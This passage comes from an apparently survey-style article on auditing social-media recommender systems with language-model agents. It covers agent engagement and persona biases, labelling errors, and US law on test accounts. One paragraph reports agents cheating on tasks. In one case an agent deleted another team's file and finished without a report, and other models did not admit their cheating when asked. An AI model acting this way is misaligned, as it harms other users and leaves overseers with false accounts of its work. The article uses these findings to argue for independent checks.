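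The measures can also disagree about the same feed. If an account interested in flat-earth theories started with a varied feed and ended up with 80% cooking videos, Pecher and colleagues would report a neutralising drift away from a conspiracy theory. Zhao and colleagues would count fewer categories and report a narrowing filter bubble. A lean score like that of Timmers and colleagues, adapted to flat-earth theories, would be zero for every cooking video and close to neutral for the whole feed.

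## How an agent's own biases can change an audit's findings

A language model can do up to three jobs in an audit. As the user, it decides which items to open, like or skip. As the operator of the page, it picks from lists, presses buttons and moves between screens. As the labeller, it sorts the recorded items into categories such as harmful or right-leaning. A bias in the user or the operator changes the feed, because the platform responds to what the account does. A bias in the labeller only changes how many of the recorded items the auditor counts in each category.

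### Agents that react to too much

The agents that Morosini and colleagues ran on X reacted to about 63% of the posts they saw, mostly by opening the replies:

| Action | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Opened the replies | 139,000 | 57.1% |
| Ignored the post | 90,151 | 37.1% |
| Liked the post | 14,095 | 5.8% |
| Followed the author | 13 | Under 0.01% |

Zhao and colleagues recorded the viewing of two people, who liked 112 of 1,719 videos (6.5%) and commented on or shared six. The agents liked posts at about the same rate, but how often they opened the replies looks unrealistic. The video data has no equivalent action, and people on X may well read replies more often than they like posts, but few would read them for more than half of their feed.

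The prompt probably contributed to this. It required at least one reaction per five posts, a rate of only 20%. But it also suggested opening the replies if "curious to see what other people think about the tweet", a condition that almost any post could meet. Unlike a person, the model gives up no time by choosing to read replies. The researchers report that only 1.17% of the gaps between reactions contained five or more ignored posts in a row. This is little evidence of whether the agents followed the rule, because an agent that ignored 37% of posts at random would produce about 0.7%.

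Other models also overestimate how much users engage. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with 200 users of the Chinese video platform Kuaishou, using three months of their activity. The real users responded positively to fewer than 10% of the items they encountered. Models such as Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3 Flash, which predicted a user's next reaction from their profile and history, overestimated engagement by 40–60%.

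X may classify an agent that opens the replies under most posts as a user who enjoys arguments. It could then show the agent more posts that start arguments, and the auditor would record a toxic feed that the agent's own habit had helped to create. After their first choices, the agents followed only 13 more accounts between them, which could push the results the other way. The algorithm's lasting influence on Gauthier and colleagues' volunteers came through the accounts they began to follow, and this process hardly took place among the agents.

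### Personas that are too typical

The Pew descriptions in the X agents' prompts summarize surveys, so they describe groups rather than individuals. For an agent playing a man from the "Populist Right", the prompt includes statistics about the group: 54% are women, and 82% think large corporations are having a negative impact on the country. A real member could be among the other 18%, or might care little about politics. GPT-4o has only this man's demographics and group to work from, so it will probably react to each post as a typical member would.

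Models can understate the differences between people even when given more information about them. Chen and colleagues described each user by 19 rates, such as how often the user liked or shared. Among real users, the variation in one person's behaviour was about 0.29 times the variation between people. For simulated users the ratio was between 0.7 and 0.87, so different users differed hardly more than the same user did at different times.

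A model can understate the differences between individuals while exaggerating the traits of their group, because it can make every member resemble the same stereotype. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) cites Cheng and colleagues (2023), who found that models tend to caricature political and marginalized groups when simulating them. Chang and colleagues (2025), whom Morosini and colleagues cite, had models generate social networks and found that the models overestimated how much people connect with others who share their politics.

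An agent that exaggerates a user's partisanship can make a platform look more partisan than it is. Suppose half the political posts in a feed come from each side, and a real conservative likes 8% of the conservative posts and 2% of the liberal ones. Then 80% of that person's likes go to conservative posts. If an agent likes 8% of the conservative posts and none of the liberal ones, all of its likes go to conservative posts. If the platform matches the next feed to these likes, the person's feed will be 80% conservative and the agent's will have no liberal posts. The auditor would then report an echo chamber that real conservatives do not experience.

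Hagar's own experiment shows that a short description of the user can by itself change a model's choices. Six models answered questions about the 2026 US midterm elections in 3,000 trials, using search results that Hagar had set in advance. In some trials, the models also received a short note about the user. A note saying that the user was a Republican shifted their citations to the right. A note saying that the user distrusted mainstream media did the same, and also raised citations of sources with misinformation or conspiracy claims by 6.3 percentage points, though this rise varied a lot between models. Hagar did not compare the models with real people who distrust the media, so the experiment cannot show whether the 6.3-point rise exaggerates how such people would choose. On a live platform, choices like these would enter the account's history and influence its later recommendations.

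#### When an agent obeys its persona

In the YouTube audit by Timmers and colleagues, partisan agents chose videos that fitted their persona 93% or 94% of the time, but neutral agents did so only 65% of the time. Over 50 steps, a neutral agent picked about 17 videos that did not fit its persona. If 12 of these favoured one side and five the other, the agent's own choices could lead YouTube to recommend more of the first side. An auditor who assumed the agent was neutral would blame YouTube for the drift.

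The 65% is hard to judge without knowing what share of the recommended videos were neutral. If that share was also 65%, an agent choosing at random would have picked neutral videos about as often.

These percentages also measure how closely the agents followed their prompts, which is different from how closely they resemble people. Someone with no strong view of the conflict may watch videos from both sides to hear both. A committed supporter of one side may watch the other side's videos out of anger, or watch something else. The neutral agents' 65% could therefore be closer to real behaviour than the partisan agents' 94%, but only data from real viewers could show whether it is.

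#### Displayed like counts

Morosini and colleagues included each post's numbers of likes, reposts and replies in the prompt because people see these numbers too, but models may give them too much weight. Век's *Как ИИ-агенты могут влиять на распространение идей в социальных сетях* (2026), an article in a Russian online newspaper, describes a study by Feng, Hitz and colleagues in the journal *npj Complexity*. The researchers gave five language models the tasks from two earlier experiments on people, one about energy policies and the other about switching to a new messaging app. The tasks mentioned how many other people supported a policy or already used the app. Overall, the models needed fewer examples of other people's choices than the human participants did before making the same choice.

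If GPT-4o treats like counts in the same way, the agents will have engaged too much with posts that were already popular. X may then have shown them more such posts, which could especially affect the results for high-reach authors. But choosing an energy policy is very different from reacting to a post, so the study only raises the possibility. Morosini and colleagues saved every post with its counts, so they could test this without running new accounts. They could show GPT-4o a sample of the posts again with the counts removed or swapped, and see how many of its decisions change.

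### Does a shared bias cancel out?

Morosini and colleagues argue that their tests of birth dates, names and locations do not need an agent that behaves like a real person. They reason that any additive bias, which shifts every account's result by the same amount, cancels out when they compare accounts with the same persona.

An invented platform shows what this argument covers. Suppose the percentage of toxic posts in an account's feed is:

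**Toxic share** = 2 + S + 4E + 3SE

S is 1 if the account has an older birth date and 0 otherwise. E is the engagement rate, the fraction of posts that the account reacts to. The term 4E means the platform shows more toxic posts to accounts that react more. The term 3SE means this response is stronger for accounts with an older birth date.

| Engagement rate | Toxic share, younger birth date | Toxic share, older birth date | Effect of the birth date |
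|---|---|---|---|
| 0.63, like the agents | 4.52% | 7.41% | 2.89 points |
| 0.06, a more human rate | 2.24% | 3.42% | 1.18 points |

At the agents' rate, 4E adds 2.52 points to both groups, so it cancels when the groups are compared, as Morosini and colleagues say. But 3SE adds 1.89 points to the older group only, so it stays in the difference between them. The effect of the birth date is 1 + 3E, so an audit with these agents would find an effect almost two and a half times as large as the effect on people with the lower rate.

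The audit could even find an effect in the wrong direction. If the last term were −3SE, the effect of an older birth date would be 1 − 3E. An older birth date would then raise the share of toxic posts by 0.82 points at the human rate but lower it by 0.89 points at the agents' rate.

Real platforms probably have such interactions. Age and location lose importance as an account's record of behaviour grows, and an agent that reacts to 63% of posts builds that record quickly. X may therefore have stopped relying on the account's birth date sooner than it would for an ordinary new user. If so, the audit underestimated the effect of the birth date, which could be one reason the average effects were close to zero. Morosini and colleagues conclude that X's response to these details depends on the persona. The persona is the behaviour policy, so if they are right, the response can also depend on how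 GPT-4o acts out the persona.

#### What the cancellation argument protects

If X ignored birth dates, S would not appear in the formula, and the two groups would get the same feeds on average at any engagement rate. However oddly GPT-4o behaves, it cannot create a systematic difference between randomly assigned accounts that share a prompt unless X responds to the detail that differs. A difference too large to be chance is therefore good evidence that X responds to that detail for at least one way of behaving. It does not establish the size or direction of the effect for real people. A result of zero does not rule out an effect, because there could be one at other engagement rates.

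The changed details also did not affect how much the agents engaged. Engagement rates ranged from 62.5% to 63.7% across the four conditions. On the invented platform, that 1.2-point gap would change the toxic share by less than 0.1 points.

The comparison between left-leaning and right-leaning personas has no such protection, because the two sides have different prompts and therefore different policies. Pew describes the Outsider Left as having "deeply negative views of the GOP". If this led GPT-4o to open the replies under every post that attacked Republicans, X might have responded with more hostile posts. Part of the large gap in toxicity between the two sides would then come from GPT-4o's idea of a left-wing user. Morosini and colleagues acknowledge that the model's engagement biases may have affected the level of amplification. They could use their logs to compare how often each persona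 reacted to toxic posts, and a similar rate on both sides would make this explanation much less likely.

### Position effects, skipped steps and shortcuts

In the audit of X, GPT-4o only names an action, and ordinary software carries it out and logs it. An agent that picks from a list or controls the whole screen can make more kinds of errors.

Timmers and colleagues' model reads a list of recommended videos and chooses one. Hagar reviews evidence that agents may choose familiar or prominent options without checking how well they suit the task, and that a longer or more positive description makes agents more likely to choose a tool. On YouTube, an agent with these tendencies would favour videos near the top of the list and videos with enthusiastic titles. YouTube decides the order, so an agent that prefers the top is partly accepting YouTube's recommendations without judging them. Its watch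 history then reflects YouTube's ranking more than the persona.

An auditor can measure an agent's position bias by giving the model the same recorded list several times in different orders. The model should keep choosing the same video if the persona is driving its choice. If it keeps choosing the same position instead, it is responding to the layout. People also favour the top of a list, so a realistic agent should do so about as much as they do.

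Agents can also skip work. The AI safety company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one case, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a file another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

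None of these scenarios is described as an audit of a recommender system, so an auditor cannot use the rates to estimate how often an agent would cheat on TikTok. But an agent told to watch 50 videos to the end might similarly open each page, read the title and move on. The account would appear to skip everything, so TikTok would have little data for personalizing its feed. If the log listed all 50 videos as watched, the auditor would conclude that watching hardly affects the feed. Shortcuts could also distort comparisons between accounts. If an agent skipped long science lectures more often than short comedy clips, TikTok would seem less responsive to an interest in science than to an interest in comedy.

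Asking the agent what it did is not a reliable check. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating when asked, and that they described the attempt as wrong less than half the time. The auditor needs a record that the agent does not write, such as screenshots, the browser's log of how long each video played, or the platform's records if available.

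The simplest protection is to give the model less to do. If ordinary software plays the video and presses the buttons, as in the audit of X, the model cannot skip those steps, but the software breaks when the platform changes its layout.

### Errors in the labels

Gemini refused to classify a few TikTok videos for Saffari and Pierri. These were concentrated among nudity and sexually suggestive content, so the study undercounts the most explicit kinds of harmful videos. The effect on the overall results was small. At worst, the refusals would change the main rates by 1 to 3 percentage points, and Italy would still have the highest.

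Refusals could distort the findings more if the same model also ran the account. If the software treats a refusal as a decision to ignore the video, the account will skip explicit videos even when its persona would have watched them. The platform would then show it fewer of them, and the auditor would credit the platform with protecting the user.

Labels also depend on which model assigns them and what input it receives. Saffari and Pierri cite a hate speech study by Fasching and Lelkes (2025), which found that models often label the same items very differently. In Saffari and Pierri's own audit, Gemini reported harm rates 3 to 12 points higher when it received whole videos than when it received still frames and text, although the ranking of countries and age groups stayed the same. Some of the disagreement comes from the task itself, since the two native speakers in each country agreed only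 moderately (a kappa of 0.54) before they discussed their differences.

#### Why steady labelling errors do not cancel

In Saffari and Pierri's test of 300 videos, Gemini missed 48 that human labellers considered harmful and wrongly flagged 24. Saffari and Pierri conclude that the rates in their audit should be read as a lower bound. This may not hold for every feed, because the balance between misses and false alarms depends on how common harmful videos are.

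Suppose a labeller correctly flags 60% of harmful videos and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. In a feed where 50% of the videos are harmful, it flags 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 10% = 35% of them, which is too low. In a feed where 10% are harmful, it flags 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 10% = 15%, which is too high. The measured difference between the two feeds is therefore 20 points, when the true difference is 40.

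So even a labeller that makes the same errors everywhere does not leave comparisons intact. If m is the fraction of harmful items it misses and f is the fraction of harmless items it flags, then:

**Measured difference** = true difference × (1 − m − f)

When the content is rare, labelling errors distort amplification ratios more than they distort differences between feeds. If 10% of the algorithmic feed and 5% of the chronological feed are harmful, the true amplification ratio is 100%. The same labeller would report 15% and 12.5%, a ratio of 20%, because most of what it flags in either feed is harmless.

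When the errors differ between groups, they can also make the groups look different when they are not. Gemini's agreement with the human labels was 0.46 in Italy, 0.36 in Sweden and 0.29 in France. Saffari and Pierri attribute this to how common harmful videos were in each country and how much the human labellers agreed with each other, rather than to Gemini being weaker in a particular language. Still, a gap of a few points between two countries could easily come from labelling errors.

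#### When related models browse and label

AutoLike used a single classifier both to steer the account and to count what appeared, which could inflate the results. Two separate models can also inflate the results if they make the same mistake. For example, if both mistake sarcastic posts about Trump for sincere praise, the audit could wrongly count those posts as evidence that X shows conservatives what they want to hear.

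Morosini and colleagues used different models to browse and to label, but both come from OpenAI and may make some of the same mistakes. This is less of a concern for their finding about toxic posts, which relies on Detoxify instead of the OpenAI labeling model.

The researchers checked the model's political and polarizing labels against 200 posts they had labelled by hand. If those posts were a random sample, only about 13 would have been left-leaning, too few to show whether the model identifies left-leaning posts as accurately as right-leaning ones.

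### Swapping the model and adding random accounts

The most direct way to test whether a finding depends on the model is to repeat part of the audit with a different model. Timmers and colleagues built their system so that auditors can swap the model for this purpose.

*LiveSim* (Xu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of model can matter. The study compared eight models with random choice at predicting what real viewers of live streams did next, such as liking, commenting or following. The table shows four of the models. The error in the mix of actions is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which Zhao and colleagues also use for escape potential. It is zero when the model's mix matches the viewer's. The last column scores how well each model predicted the rarer actions of following, sending a private message or joining a group.

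| Policy | Actions predicted correctly | Error in the mix of actions | Score for rarer steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 15% | 0.34 | 35 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 57% | 0.13 | 21 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54% | 0.16 | 51 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 52% | 0.03 | 40 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 47% | 0.06 | 59 |

GPT-4o-mini predicted the most individual actions correctly but did worse than random choice on the rarer steps. Xu and colleagues explain that some models gain accuracy by usually predicting a generic comment, which is often right but loses the variety of real behaviour. An auditor who picked a model by accuracy alone could end up with agents that almost never follow anyone.

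Swapping models can reveal a bias that differs between them, but not one they share. Models from several companies overestimate how much people engage, so two agents built on different models can produce similar results that are both wrong.

Random-choice accounts, which Timmers and colleagues' software can also run, provide a different check. On X, an auditor could run accounts that react to 63% of posts, with the same mix of actions as the agents, but choose the posts at random. If their feeds became as toxic as those of the left-leaning agents, frequent reactions alone could explain the result. If not, the choice of posts must matter too, and the auditor could then ask whether real people make similar choices.

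The random accounts do not solve the problem of the engagement rate, so the auditor should vary that rate. For half of the accounts, the software could carry out only some of GPT-4o's requests to open an item, for example one in ten. The persona's preferences would stay the same, but its overall engagement rate would fall from 63% to about 12%. On the invented platform, the effect of the birth date would be 2.89 points in one half and about 1.35 in the other, which would show the auditor that the effect depends on engagement. This needs more accounts or gives less precise results for each group, but it tests the cancellation argument instead of assuming it.

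### Learning from what people did

Zhao and colleagues' full results for their first person separate the effect of training on real behaviour from that of a written persona. The figures are average errors in predicting viewing time:

| | No persona | With persona |
|---|---|---|
| No training on behaviour | 1.24 | 1.16 |
| Training on behaviour | 0.63 | 0.62 |

Adding the persona alone cut the error by about 6%, while training alone cut it by 49%. The test used only about 94 videos, so the small gap between the two trained versions could be chance. For the second person, the usual method of training on examples raised the average error from 19 to 24 seconds, and a further stage of reinforcement learning brought it back to 19.

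In Chen and colleagues' study of Kuaishou users, Qwen3-235B predicted a user's reactions better when it had that user's real history. With the history, it scored 0.67 at telling which items the user would react to, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Without the history it scored 0.52, and with another user's history 0.49, so a demographic profile alone was almost useless for predicting an individual's reactions. Most audit personas consist of little more than a profile and some opinions.

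Records of other people seem to help less. In *OmniSimulator*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained small models on 9,881 examples from 200 Kuaishou users and tested them on 200 other users. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on the users' actions alone raised its overall score only from 30.8 to 31.6, and letting it "think" before answering made no difference. Adding step-by-step reasoning about the user's habits, recent mood and interest in the item to the training examples raised the score to 41.4 and reduced the model's tendency to predict too many positive reactions. Three people who attempted a sample of the same kinds of task scored 56.

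The researchers acknowledge that the smaller model may have inherited biases from the larger model that wrote the reasoning. All the users came from one platform and the same three months, and the method may not transfer to X or to American politics.

Auditors who use a commercial model often cannot retrain it, but they can correct its instructions. Xu and colleagues compared a model's predictions with each viewer's actions and had the model write rules to explain the mismatches, in the form "when this happens, the viewer becomes more trusting". For Doubao 1.8, the rules reduced the error in the mix of actions from 0.053 to 0.030, but raised the share of correct predictions only from 50.7% to 51.9%.

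In that test, the researchers put the viewer's real action back into the history after every prediction, so a mistake at one step could not affect the next. During an audit, the agent's mistakes stay in its history. If it wrongly likes an angry post, the platform may show it ten more, and a small error in its policy can grow into a large difference in its feed. Auditors should therefore also run a calibrated agent on a simulated platform before relying on it, so they can follow the errors over hundreds of steps.

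### Correcting labels and recording versions

Labelling errors are easier to fix than errors in behaviour, because the auditor can go back to the saved items. If people label a random sample, the auditor can estimate how many harmful items the model misses (m) and how many harmless ones it flags (f), and then correct the rate:

**Corrected rate** = (measured rate − f) ÷ (1 − m − f)

In the earlier example, the correction turns the measured 35% back into (0.35 − 0.10) ÷ 0.50 = 50%. The auditor needs reliable values of m and f for every group compared, such as each country or each side of politics. The correction also magnifies any error in these values, so an auditor whose labeller makes many mistakes needs a large human-labelled sample. Saffari and Pierri spent about $49 on labelling thousands of videos with Gemini, and they identify human annotation as the remaining bottleneck.

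The human-labelled sample is more useful if it comes from the items the agents saw, since items found by searching are often easier to classify. It should include items the model refused to label and extra examples of rare categories. The auditor can then weight the results to match the feed. Labelling with a model from a different company than the browsing model would reduce the risk of shared mistakes, but auditors still need human labels to detect those that remain.

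All of these checks fail if the model changes during the audit. Hagar notes that a company's name for a model may not always refer to the same underlying model. The experiment software therefore records both the model requested and the one the provider reports using, and keeps every other component at a fixed version. It also runs the conditions in random order, so that an unannounced update is unlikely to affect one condition more than another. An audit on a live platform can get much the same protection by running all groups at once. Auditors can avoid the problem altogether by downloading and keeping an open-weight model, though its biases will also stay the same.

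## Terms of service, computer-misuse law and research ethics

Swapping models, adding random accounts and varying how often agents react all require more accounts, each of which breaks the rules on most platforms. The platform can close the accounts or sue the auditor, and in some circumstances the auditor could be committing a crime. Even a lawful audit can affect people who never agreed to take part, such as those whose posts the agents like.

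### What the platforms forbid

Platforms often revise their terms of service, but recent versions treat test accounts similarly. X bans scraping "in any form, for any purpose" without its written consent. TikTok bars "automated scripts" that collect information from the service or interact with it. YouTube bars access by "any automated means" without permission, except for public search engines. Meta forbids automated data collection without permission, and Facebook also requires people to use their everyday name and keep a single personal account. X allows pseudonyms but bans fake accounts and specifically forbids automated likes.

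The usual penalty for breaking a platform's terms is suspension, which TikTok imposed on some of the accounts run by Mosnar and colleagues and by Ibrahim and colleagues. A platform can also sue for breach of contract, but it usually has to show what the breach cost it, which is hard if the accounts only read and liked posts. In November 2024 X tried to avoid this problem by setting damages in its terms of $15,000 per million posts for anyone who views more than a million in 24 hours. Audits of X have stayed well below that limit. Ye and colleagues collected about 230,000 posts a day, and Morosini and colleagues' agents handled slightly more than 230,000 in their whole audit.

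### Whether breaking the terms is a crime

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorized access. Companies can also sue under it if a violation costs them at least $5,000 in a year. If breaking a website's terms were enough to remove authorization, most sock-puppet audits in the United States would be federal crimes.

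Christian Sandvig, who had co-written *Auditing Algorithms*, sued the US government over this risk in 2016 with three other researchers and a journalism organization. By the end of the case, the only remaining plaintiffs were the computer scientists Christopher Wilson and Alan Mislove. They planned to put fictitious job seekers and job postings on hiring websites and check whether race, gender or age affected how the sites ranked candidates. They would label every fictitious profile and posting as fake and pay any fees the sites charged.

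In *Sandvig v. Barr*, decided on March 27, 2020, Judge John Bates of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia concluded that researchers would not violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) by creating test accounts that broke websites' terms of service. He reasoned that terms of service are long and change often, so they do not give people fair warning of what is criminal. If breaking them were a crime, he added, each website could write its own criminal law. He held that people access a computer without authorization only when they bypass an "authentication gate", such as a password meant for somebody else. Researchers who log in with a username and password they created for a test account do not bypass such a gate.

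Morosini and colleagues rely on this case in a footnote to their audit of X, calling it a 2018 decision that "allowed researchers to violate platforms' terms of service for research purposes". The date is wrong, because the opinion they link to is from 2020. The 2018 ruling in the same case, then called *Sandvig v. Sessions*, dismissed most of the researchers' claims and only let one go forward.

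The description is also too broad. Bates decided that breaking a consumer website's terms is not, by itself, a crime under the CFAA. That applies to everyone and gives researchers no special permission. Bates did not decide whether the First Amendment protects such research, because the case became moot once he found that the planned research was not criminal. He also noted that breaking the terms "may have consequences for civil liability", so X could still bring a contract claim. The team had checked with a law clinic that its approach was legal, so it may have had better grounds than the footnote gives.

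The ruling also does not bind courts outside the District of Columbia, as the law firm ZwillGen (2020) pointed out. Much of Morosini and colleagues' team was at MIT in Massachusetts, where a federal appeals court had suggested in 2003 that a website's terms could define what access is forbidden. Bates left open whether using false or borrowed business information to enter a restricted part of a site would be a crime. An auditor who borrows somebody's phone number to pass verification could face a similar question.

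The Supreme Court narrowed the CFAA the following year in *Van Buren v. United States*. Justice Barrett's majority opinion (2021) concerned a former police sergeant who had searched a law enforcement database for a licence plate in exchange for money. According to the Congressional Research Service (2021), someone who is authorized to obtain information for certain purposes does not violate the CFAA by obtaining it for another.

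The Court compared access to a gate that is either open or closed to a given user. In an analysis for Lawfare, the law professor Orin Kerr concluded that the CFAA "does not make it a crime to break a promise online". But he pointed to a footnote in which the Court declined to say whether a contract can close a gate or only a technical barrier can. Paul Ohm, a law professor who uses such research methods, was more optimistic in the American Constitution Society's *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren*, where he expected lower courts to rule out liability based on terms of service.

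Prosecutors also have little interest in bringing such cases. In 2022 the Justice Department announced that breaking a website's terms would not by itself justify federal charges, and gave fictional accounts on hiring, housing and rental sites as an example. A later administration could withdraw that policy. The government had offered similar reassurance in *Sandvig*, but the head of its computer-crime section would not testify that prosecution was impossible, and Bates found that the researchers still faced a credible threat of it.

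### False accounts as a breach of contract

Contract law is a more realistic threat to auditors, as hiQ Labs's dispute with LinkedIn shows. hiQ sold analyses of companies' employees based on public LinkedIn profiles. LinkedIn ordered it to stop in 2017, and hiQ sued to keep its access. Scrapers often cite the case because the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, found serious grounds for thinking that scraping public pages does not violate the CFAA, even after the website objects.

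hiQ then did badly on the contract. It had hired contractors to check profiles by hand while logged in, and when LinkedIn detected them, they registered under false identities. According to Neuburger (2022), in *Court Finds hiQ Breached LinkedIn’s Terms Prohibiting Scraping*, a federal court ruled that both the scraping and the false accounts breached LinkedIn's user agreement. It left the scraping claim for trial, because LinkedIn may have known about the scraping since 2014 and had even let its employees attend hiQ's conferences. On the false accounts, LinkedIn won without a trial, as Privacy World's *Federal Court Rules in Favor of LinkedIn’s Breach of Contract Claim* (2022) reports.

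The companies settled a month later. Neuburger (2022), in *hiQ and LinkedIn Reach Settlement in Landmark Scraping Case*, lists the terms: a judgment of $500,000 against hiQ, deletion of its LinkedIn data and scraping code, and a permanent ban on scraping LinkedIn or creating fake accounts there. hiQ also accepted that LinkedIn "may establish liability" under the CFAA for hiQ's use of fake accounts to enter password-protected pages. That seems to conflict with *Sandvig*, but it sets no precedent because the companies agreed on the wording and no court found it correct.

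The part of hiQ v. LinkedIn that favours scrapers concerns pages that anyone can open without logging in, so it gives auditors little help. Studying a personalized feed usually takes an account, which puts an auditor closer to the contractors who registered accounts on hiQ's instructions. The court held hiQ liable for those registrations, so a university could not avoid responsibility by having students or contractors register the accounts. However, hiQ's whole business depended on LinkedIn's data. A platform would find it harder to show that a few hundred test accounts had caused it a serious loss.

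### Warning letters and AI browsing agents

An auditor who has received a cease-and-desist letter from a platform runs a much greater legal risk than one who has only broken its terms. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit considered a company that accessed Facebook with users' permission, using login details they had shared. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that, under the ruling, a platform can revoke a third party's access even when users consent, and continuing after a cease-and-desist letter violates the CFAA. The websites in *Sandvig* had sent no letters, so Bates did not decide whether one would matter. Ohm lists this among the questions that *Van Buren* left open.

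In 2026 the Ninth Circuit had to apply these ideas to an AI agent. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. The assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions, much as an audit agent sends posts to a language model and gets back an action. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep the assistant off its site. It also objected that Comet did not identify itself as an agent; that identification would have let Amazon block it. A lower court had ordered Perplexity to stop.

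Judge Milan Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, lifted that order on August 4. Smith reasoned that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers, because the assistant is a tool and Perplexity's servers never communicate with Amazon's. The court rejected a further request from Amazon in September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Smith's ruling covers only the meaning of "access" in the CFAA and a similar California law, on the facts available so far, and the case returned to the lower court.

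By this reasoning, the auditor would probably be the one accessing the platform, not a company that merely supplies the audit agent's model. In the Amazon case, a company wrote the software and its customers used it. An auditor usually does both, so a court would have nobody else to assign the access to. Smith thought it unlikely that Congress meant to criminalize people who use Comet on Amazon, but those people were ordinary customers, whereas an audit agent's account is in the name of a fictitious person.

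Smith also noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the ruling but warns that Perplexity may face other claims. In comments on the same article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks how the decision affects users, and whether Amazon could now bring claims against them instead.

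### How platforms have acted against auditors

Platforms have often stopped research without going to court. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who ran the Ad Observatory, a project in which volunteers installed a browser extension that copied the political ads they saw. Facebook said it had to protect privacy under an agreement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). An FTC official replied publicly that the agreement did not prevent Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research.

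AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin research and advocacy group, ended a study of Instagram the same summer. About 1,500 volunteers had donated data from their feeds, and the group had reported that Instagram favoured pictures of people showing bare skin. AlgorithmWatch said Facebook had threatened "more formal engagement" if the project did not comply with Facebook's terms. The group said it shut the project down because it could not risk a lawsuit with such a large company. Facebook denied threatening to sue.

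A later case suggests that such projects are legally safer than either group could have known. Meta sued BrandTotal, a company whose browser extension recorded what its users saw on Facebook. Smith recounts that in 2022 a federal court declined to apply the CFAA to this passive collection, because the extension read only data that Meta had already sent to users. The decision did not settle whether such extensions breach Meta's terms. An audit agent does more than read the data it receives, so it would be harder to defend on this basis.

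X has been more willing to sue. In July 2023 it sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that had scraped posts for reports criticizing X's moderation. X argued that the scraping broke its terms and that the reports had driven away advertisers. A judge dismissed the case on March 25, 2024 (Knight First Amendment Institute, *Order (granting CCDH's Motion to Dismiss)*, 2024). The judge concluded that the case "is about punishing the Defendants for their speech" (Kolodny, *Lawsuit filed by Elon Musk's X against non-profit CCDH thrown out*).

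X appealed. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*, the Ninth Circuit's judges seemed sceptical at the hearing. One questioned X's claim for contract damages, and another doubted that a nonprofit could be liable for publishing true information. The appeal still appears to be undecided.

A victory for CCDH would not establish that researchers may ignore terms of service. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Federal Judge Dismisses Elon Musk’s X Corp.’s Lawsuit Against Nonprofit Researchers* explains that the institute and other civil liberties groups had argued against using contract claims to recover money for damage to a company's reputation. That argument would not apply if X sued an auditor only for the cost of finding and removing fake accounts. X also lost a case involving a different kind of scraping claim in May 2024, partly on copyright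 grounds, according to Techdirt's *Musk’s ExTwitter Fumbles Copyright Law, Loses Data Scraping Lawsuit* (2024).

X's dispute with the watchdog Media Matters comes closest to a sock-puppet audit. In 2023 Media Matters published screenshots of major brands' advertisements beside pro-Nazi posts. X complained that the group had produced these pairings by using an account that followed only extremists and large advertisers, and by refreshing its feed repeatedly. This objection to the behaviour policy is fair if readers took the screenshots as typical of what users saw. X sued over the article in several countries. *X Can Still Sue Media Matters In Ireland, 9th Circ. Rules* (Varona, 2025) reports that in December 2025 the Ninth Circuit lifted an order that had blocked the Irish case. Auditors who are legally safe in one country may therefore still have to pay to defend a lawsuit in another.

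### The argument over a safe harbour

Platforms have good reasons for banning fake accounts. Spammers and propagandists use the same methods as auditors, and a platform cannot easily tell them apart. Automated accounts also distort the numbers that creators and advertisers rely on, and scraped posts can reach people their authors would never have trusted with them. Goldman accepts that websites need some legal power to keep out hostile traffic, but adds that they will claim more power than they need.

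Language models strengthen the platforms' case. An agent cost about 11 cents to run in Timmers and colleagues' trial, and at that price a small group can afford thousands of believable accounts. Someone running an influence campaign could also use the code and prompts that auditors publish.

Researchers answer that the company under audit wrote the terms. If X can forbid test accounts, it can decide whether anyone checks its algorithm, and who. The housing audits of the 1970s also relied on deception, and they would have found little if testers had needed the landlord's permission. The threat of legal action can be enough to stop research, as when AlgorithmWatch abandoned its study without ever going to court.

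A safe harbour would protect auditors from legal action if they followed certain rules. In 2018 the Knight Institute asked Facebook to add one to its terms of service, so that journalists and researchers could use temporary research accounts and collect data automatically, with privacy safeguards. Facebook did not adopt the proposal. In 2021 US senators proposed putting a safe harbour into law through the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act. It would have covered automated collection, donated data and research accounts, but Congress has not passed the Act. European law instead gives some researchers a right to platform data.

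If auditors had to register their agents' accounts with the platform in advance, the platform could show those accounts a cleaner feed. A university or regulator could instead keep the list of accounts and release it when the audit ends, so that the platform could remove them and correct its figures. Rules for these audits could also limit the number of accounts and ban them from posting, which would distinguish most audits from influence campaigns.

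### Agents that post

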